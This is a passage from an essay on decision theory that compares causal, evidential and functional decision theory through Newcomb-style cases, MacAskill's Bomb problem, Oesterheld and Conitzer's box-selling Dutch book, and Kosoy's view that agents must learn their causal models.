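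The two approaches give different answers when separate designers happen to build matching agents. Checks on the code and its behaviour would show a match, so p-FDT would recommend that both agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But if an experimenter installed a different procedure in one agent, the other wouldn't change, so the randomised trial that exposes the gene test would also find no dependence between these two agents. p-FDT can still recommend cooperation only because its third step assumes that choosing one's own policy also sets the matching one. A match doesn't establish this, since two processes can behave identically even if changing one wouldn't affect the other. The assumption is FDT's original claim about logical dependence, restricted to cases where an agent can verify the match.

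## Can decision theories be compared without such a model?

We had to know how each predictor worked to distinguish the gene test from the simulation. Many academic decision theorists think that rational advice doesn't require this kind of knowledge. On this view, someone who has to choose wants to know which option is best, given what they believe and want, and how they came to reason as they do isn't one of their options.

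### The advice view

Bentham's Bulldog holds that decision theories are about which decisions are "wise and sensible", and that which dispositions to have and how to program an AI are questions for other subjects. On this "advice view", a theory takes an agent's present beliefs, preferences and options, and picks out the rational option.

Suppose two agents each give the opaque box a 50% chance of being full, and are sure that their choice can't affect it. A designer built one to reason as it does, and the other learned to in a philosophy seminar. For both, CDT values taking one box at $500,000 and taking two at $501,000. If the first agent suspects that its designer also filled the boxes, it may treat its choice as evidence about their contents, which can change what EDT recommends. The suspicion would have the same effect even if it were false.

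CDT requires causal beliefs about what the act will bring about. In Lewis's version, the agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about how the things it cares about depend causally on its present act. The agent doesn't need any view about what caused that act.

Schwarz gives the advice view its most forceful example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A person has done something that would ruin them if it became public, and can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain never to face such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the blackmailer has already made the threat and the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

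According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can say that two-boxing is rational in a "conditional" sense, meaning that it is rational given the agent's circumstances, regardless of any mistakes that led to them. Two-boxing can be rational in this sense even for someone who was foolish not to become a one-boxer earlier.

One reader called the definition of decision theory in Bentham's Bulldog's post "tendentious". The complaint is fair if the definition is meant to refute FDT, since the meaning of "decision theory" doesn't determine whether a blackmail victim should pay. But someone who holds the advice view can give up the name "decision theory" and still claim that the victim should pay.

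### A standard and a way of meeting it

William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the two sides often evaluate different things. One is a *criterion of rightness*, a standard that makes an act right or wrong, and the other is a *decision procedure*, which someone follows when choosing. In chess, the standard of success is checkmating the opponent's king, but players who thought only about that would play badly. They do better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

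MacAskill says he is very glad that he doesn't run CDT, EDT or FDT, because no brain could do the calculations at every moment. Which procedure is best also depends on the world. For example, nobody should want their child to follow FDT in a country that burns FDT's followers at the stake. He concludes that FDT, read as a theory of which procedure to run, isn't a rival to CDT and EDT, which are criteria for judging acts.

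Even on this view, ranking *procedures* requires facts about who examines them and what happens as a result, so the claim that we can do without a causal model applies only to criteria.

MacAskill's own proposal is "global" expected utility theory, under which we can evaluate anything, including acts, characters, rules and dispositions. The right one of each kind is the one with the highest expected utility, which global CDT calculates as CDT does. Under global CDT, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act while a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because other people can tell cooperators from defectors and treat cooperators better. MacAskill rejects the label "rational irrationality" for this combination, because the act of cooperating is irrational and the disposition to cooperate is rational, so no single thing is both.

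To apply global CDT, we still have to specify *when* we assess the disposition. With the nine o'clock scan, becoming a one-boxer at eight made the agent richer, but becoming one at ten did not. The act of one-boxing at noon was worth $1,000 less than two-boxing, whatever the predictor had examined. So we can use global CDT to evaluate the act without a history of the agent's procedure, but we need that history to evaluate the disposition.

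Schwarz points out that a designer can also change what an agent wants. Suppose two clones each choose whether to confess. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, that clone goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. But an agent that cares about its clone's years in prison as much as its own counts two years in total if both stay silent, and ten in every other case. Silence is never worse than confessing and sometimes better, so CDT recommends it. A follower of CDT who is proud enough will also refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would therefore build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still two-box, but he thinks Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

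### The bomb in the left box

The advice view and FDT conflict in MacAskill's "Bomb" case. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict which box it would take. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and left both boxes empty if she predicted Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

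CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for Right. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's decision function output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done so too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle that any decision theory should respect in his view. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each option would yield should take the option that yields the most.

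The case for Left compares policies as they stood before the prediction:

| Policy on seeing the bomb | If the prediction is right | If it is wrong (one in a trillion trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Take Right | There is a bomb, and the agent pays $100 | There is no bomb, and the agent takes Left for free |
| Take Left | There is no bomb, and the agent takes Left for free | There is a bomb, and the agent burns to death |

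The second policy has the higher expected value unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

This table assumes that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do *on seeing a bomb*. MacAskill's story doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. A commenter pointed out that if the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, as anyone would, and the predictor puts no bomb there. A real agent that sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and that its own response to bombs had no influence on the prediction. Updateless theories recommend Right in that version. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, rewrites the case so that the predictor explicitly forecasts the response to a bomb.

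If the simulated agent does see a bomb, the real one may wonder whether it is the simulation. Suppose it counts both runs equally and cares only about what happens to the real agent. An agent that takes Right on seeing a bomb will see one in the simulation and almost certainly another in reality, so it should think it has about a 50% chance of being real. CDT then recommends Right, since saving the real agent $100 isn't worth an even chance of killing it. An agent that takes Left almost never sees a real bomb, so when it sees one, it should be nearly certain that it is simulated, and CDT recommends Left. Whichever option the agent tends to take, it ends up with beliefs that make CDT recommend that option. MacAskill can exclude this by stipulating that the agent is certain it is real, but then simulated agents falsely believe they are real.

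### One dispute or two?

Abram Demski replied to MacAskill in the comments on the critique, comparing the person who takes Left and burns to a gambler who lost a bet despite odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The gambler can't fairly complain that the bet was irrational just because he now knows how the dice fell.

The comparison with the gambler holds for the policy but is weaker for the act. The gambler can't withdraw his bet once he has lost, though he would if he could, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still take the other box.

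Demski answers, in line with his definition of decision problems, that a story needs a "construction", meaning a well-specified way of putting agents into its situation. He says we should judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction. The bomb story mentions a predictor and her error rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible, and Demski counts them. Suppose we delete the predictor and say only that Left is deadly and Right costs $100. This is the same problem as before for CDT and EDT, but a completely different one for FDT, which now recommends Right. The two sides disagree about whether the history that produced a choice is part of the problem.

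MacAskill thought that judging by earlier probabilities would have absurd results outside such stories. In his example, someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has tasted both kinds and now prefers hummus, would have to order avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by the earlier probabilities is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like. An updateless agent therefore still responds to evidence. It differs from other agents only when its response to one observation affects what happens in cases where it observes something else.

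Global CDT offers a way to reconcile the two sides by holding that Right is the rational act, although a tendency to take Left was the rational disposition to have before the prediction. Schmied proposes a similar reconciliation, treating FDT's recommendations as a commitment to one's past self. In Schmied's retelling, the agent knows that taking Left is irrational by ordinary standards but takes it out of loyalty.

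Schmied nevertheless thinks that global CDT misses something, and returns to the psychologist who asks for $5 after tails and would have paid $1,000,000 after heads. If the laws of nature had settled the toss, heads could never have happened. An agent that knows the coin landed tails therefore sees no benefit even in being *disposed* to pay. A supporter of global CDT can reply that we should assess the disposition before the agent learns the result. But this is a further choice, because the definition of global CDT doesn't specify when to assess dispositions.

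Demski rejects the reconciliation. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best acts. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he objects that by CDT's own standard, its followers should stop using it. He thinks distinguishing acts from procedures makes this mismatch clearer without removing it. Demski has also argued that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other.

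A defender of CDT can answer that the decisions in the bomb case do share a purpose, which is to stay alive and save money. They conflict because the agent has more information when making the later one. The chess comparison also supports MacAskill. A player who normally keeps the queen back will bring it out to give checkmate, because keeping it back was only a way of winning. By the same reasoning, someone who adopted a policy to stay alive and save money should abandon it when following it means certain death.

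But Demski is right that the reconciliation doesn't end the dispute. The person in front of the boxes has to take one of them. MacAskill would tell them to take Right, and Demski would tell them that taking Left is best. These are incompatible answers to the question "What should I do now?", so they can't both be right. The reconciliation works only for those who, like Schmied's agent, accept that taking Left is an irrational act.

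### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about blackmail from neutral premises. It might help to find a case where a theory's recommendations fail by its own followers' standards, since that wouldn't depend on anyone's intuitions about bombs. Oesterheld and Conitzer claim to have found one in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021).

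A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would *not* take. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate. The buyer cares only about the average gain and cannot randomize in a way the seller can't predict.

A box that the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller was wrong. Buying therefore has an average result of

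0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT uses this figure and recommends buying neither box. CDT uses the buyer's probabilities from before it considers its own choice as evidence. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted the first or the second box, and *p*₀ the probability that she predicted neither. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, these two add up to 1 + *p*₀. At least one of the boxes therefore has a chance of 50% or more of being full, and buying it is worth at least

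0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So CDT recommends buying a box, and a buyer who follows CDT loses 25 cents on average. As soon as the buyer has paid, they agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

A two-boxer can say that followers of EDT lose out as well. If the seller's errors are split evenly, someone who declines can give each box an 87.5% chance of being full, so by CDT's calculation they pass up an expected $1.625. This repeats the disagreement over Newcomb's problem. But in Newcomb's problem the two-boxer always leaves with at least $1,000, whereas here the buyer could have kept its money and chooses an act that loses money on average.

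Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. On Sunday the seller makes her prediction. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows all the rules but can't commit itself on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday:

| What the buyer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Pays on Monday | Loses $0.20 for certain |
| Refuses on Monday and buys a box on Tuesday | Loses $0.25 on average |
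| Refuses on Monday and buys nothing on Tuesday | Loses nothing |

On Monday, a follower of CDT expects to buy a box on Tuesday. It treats that purchase like any other future event, one that loses $0.25 on average, so it pays $0.20 to avoid it. This is a "Dutch book", a series of offers that leads someone to accept a sure loss although they could have refused everything. An agent that followed EDT on Monday would also pay if it knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the mistake seems to be Tuesday's choice.

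### What does the seller have to know?

The argument doesn't require any account of why the buyer follows CDT. The seller could scan the buyer's reasoning or rely on a gene, as long as she is 75% accurate whichever box the buyer takes, given everything the buyer knows. To this extent, the theories can be compared without a causal model of the agent's decision procedure.

It does require the buyer to be predictable in a way that it cannot fully take into account. The two boxes may have equal value under CDT, in which case something else determines which one the buyer takes, such as a habit of picking whatever comes first in the alphabet. The seller's prediction must reflect this habit. If the buyer could also take full account of the habit and became certain that it would take the first box, it would think that box had a 25% chance of being full and the other at least a 75% chance, and CDT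 would recommend switching.

The seller's predictions don't need to be very accurate. Suppose she predicts which box the buyer will take with 55% accuracy and puts $2.10 in the other one. According to CDT, at least one of the boxes is worth 5 cents more than its price, but the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds against people than it lost. A seller who has a deterministic program's source code could in principle predict its choices perfectly.

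A buyer who could choose by tossing a coin whose outcome nobody can predict would gain $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to taking whichever box looks best, and an extra cent in one of the boxes may be enough to break the tie. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer using a coin. Tossing a coin would then *cause* a loss, so a follower of CDT wouldn't do it.

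### How can CDT reply?

One reply is to accept the sure loss. CDT already gives different advice about Newcomb's problem before and after the scan, and most decision theorists don't consider this a flaw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that a sequence of choices should be judged only by judging each choice in it, because nobody can carry out the whole sequence at will. On this view, if both choices are rational, the sequence is rational too, even though it guarantees a loss.

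Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the scan changes what a commitment can influence, but nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The first version of the offer involves only one choice, so a principle about sequences of choices doesn't apply to it.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On the version of CDT he prefers, an act must maximise expected utility at the time of choice, after the agent has taken its own inclinations into account. None of the three options passes this test. A buyer who leans towards one box has reason to prefer the other, and a buyer who leans towards declining has reason to buy. The buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

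If the seller *can* foresee it, Schwarz thinks there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He finds declining intuitively better than buying, but could understand someone who said that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here. Paying $0.20 would then be a sensible precaution for someone who expects to buy a box foolishly. On this view, CDT doesn't recommend the bad purchase, but it gives a predictable agent no advice about Tuesday, which is a serious gap in a theory meant to guide choices.

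Other replies change the theory. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* appeals to a dislike of risk to defend CDT in a similar case that includes an attractive safe option. That doesn't help Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer, who they stipulate is indifferent to risk. They suggest that a buyer could instead consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution on which it does worst. For each box, there is a distribution on which it is probably empty, so this buyer declines to buy. The same buyer can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

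A buyer could also follow on Tuesday the plan it would have chosen on Monday. It would then refuse to pay to cancel the sale, but it could still buy a box, so it would avoid only the certain loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer also note that an agent following this approach can choose differently because of an unrelated earlier decision. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, undergoes the predictor's scan on Friday and faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If it follows the plan that CDT would have favoured at its first decision, it takes one box, but it would take both if it hadn't had the peppermint decision to make.

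Schwarz also discusses a harder case, by Dmitri Gallow. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with. She puts nothing in that box, $100 in the next and a bill for $100 in the one after that. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that keeps its first box gets $0 but would have gained $40 by swapping. An agent that swaps loses $60 but would have lost $100 by keeping its box. CDT therefore recommends swapping in either case, and staying undecided isn't an improvement.

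Schwarz replies that the arrangement disfavours followers of CDT. The predictor has foreseen who will swap, so an EDT follower's first box contains $0 and a CDT follower's contains a bill for $100. This is the two-boxer's usual defence, and it depends on what the predictor responds to, a question that a test of internal coherence was supposed to avoid.

### Where would the model come from?

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects to both sides. In a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden 2019), Kosoy argues that real agents have to learn what they know, whereas philosophers give the agent a finished model of its situation and then ask how it should choose. Kosoy holds that a type of model is meaningful only together with a method for learning models of that type. Drawing an arrow from choice to contents, or leaving it out, means little until we say what experience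 would lead an agent to draw it.

Kosoy expects an agent to take one box if it plays Newcomb's game many times and learns from its rewards. The agent notices that money appears when it takes one box, so in its learned model the choice causes the money, even though the choice has no physical influence on whether the money is there. Similarly, someone who repeatedly bought boxes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller would find three quarters of them empty and would stop buying.

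This depends on how the predictor works, as it did for the learners that Bell and colleagues studied. In the discussion that followed, Kosoy distinguished between predictors that learn from the agent's past choices and predictors that analyse the agent's source code and ignore its choices. Learners come to take one box with the first kind and both boxes with the second.

Kosoy thinks that learners can also handle a repeated version of XOR blackmail, the earlier case of the termites and the letter. The agent uses "incomplete" models, which describe part of the world and leave the rest open, and it values each model by the result it guarantees. Suppose termites appear in 10% of rounds and cost $1,000,000:

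- One model contains only the claim that termites appear 10% of the time, whatever the agent does. It guarantees an average loss of no more than $100,000 per round if the agent never pays.
- Another contains only the claim that there are no termites whenever the agent pays. This fits everything the agent observes, but guarantees nothing in rounds without a letter, so the loss could be $1,000,000.

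The agent acts on the first model and refuses to pay. It reaches CDT's recommendation without anyone telling it which events cause which.

The problem of the psychologist with the coin is different, because no observation after tails could teach an agent that it would have received $1,000,000 after heads *because* it would have paid after tails. If the agent can commit itself visibly before the toss, it can try both commitments and compare the results. If it can't, Kosoy doubts that we should expect even a sophisticated agent to solve the problem.

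Demski agreed that we shouldn't separate learning from choosing, but worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it had learned enough. Kosoy suggested commitments that expire. They also disagreed about an agent that cares much more about the present round than about later ones. Kosoy thought it should take both boxes, because it prefers the immediate gain. Demski replied that a good predictor could foresee this choice before the first round, so the agent would get less even in the round it cares about most.

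The bomb case looks doubtful by Kosoy's standard. An agent would have to see trillions of trillions of predictions to confirm from a record of successes that a predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. It might instead understand the predictor's machinery well enough to work out the error rate, but MacAskill's story doesn't include such knowledge. Someone who holds the advice view can still ask what a person with these beliefs should do, however they came by them. Kosoy objects that the beliefs have no clear meaning for an agent that could never have learned them.

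Learning also has limits as a source of causal models. If a predictor reads only the agent's source code, the agent can learn by trial and error that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more than taking one. But it can't learn this way what it would have earned with different code, because it has played every round with the same code. To find that out, it would have to watch other agents and know whether their code was the only relevant difference between them.
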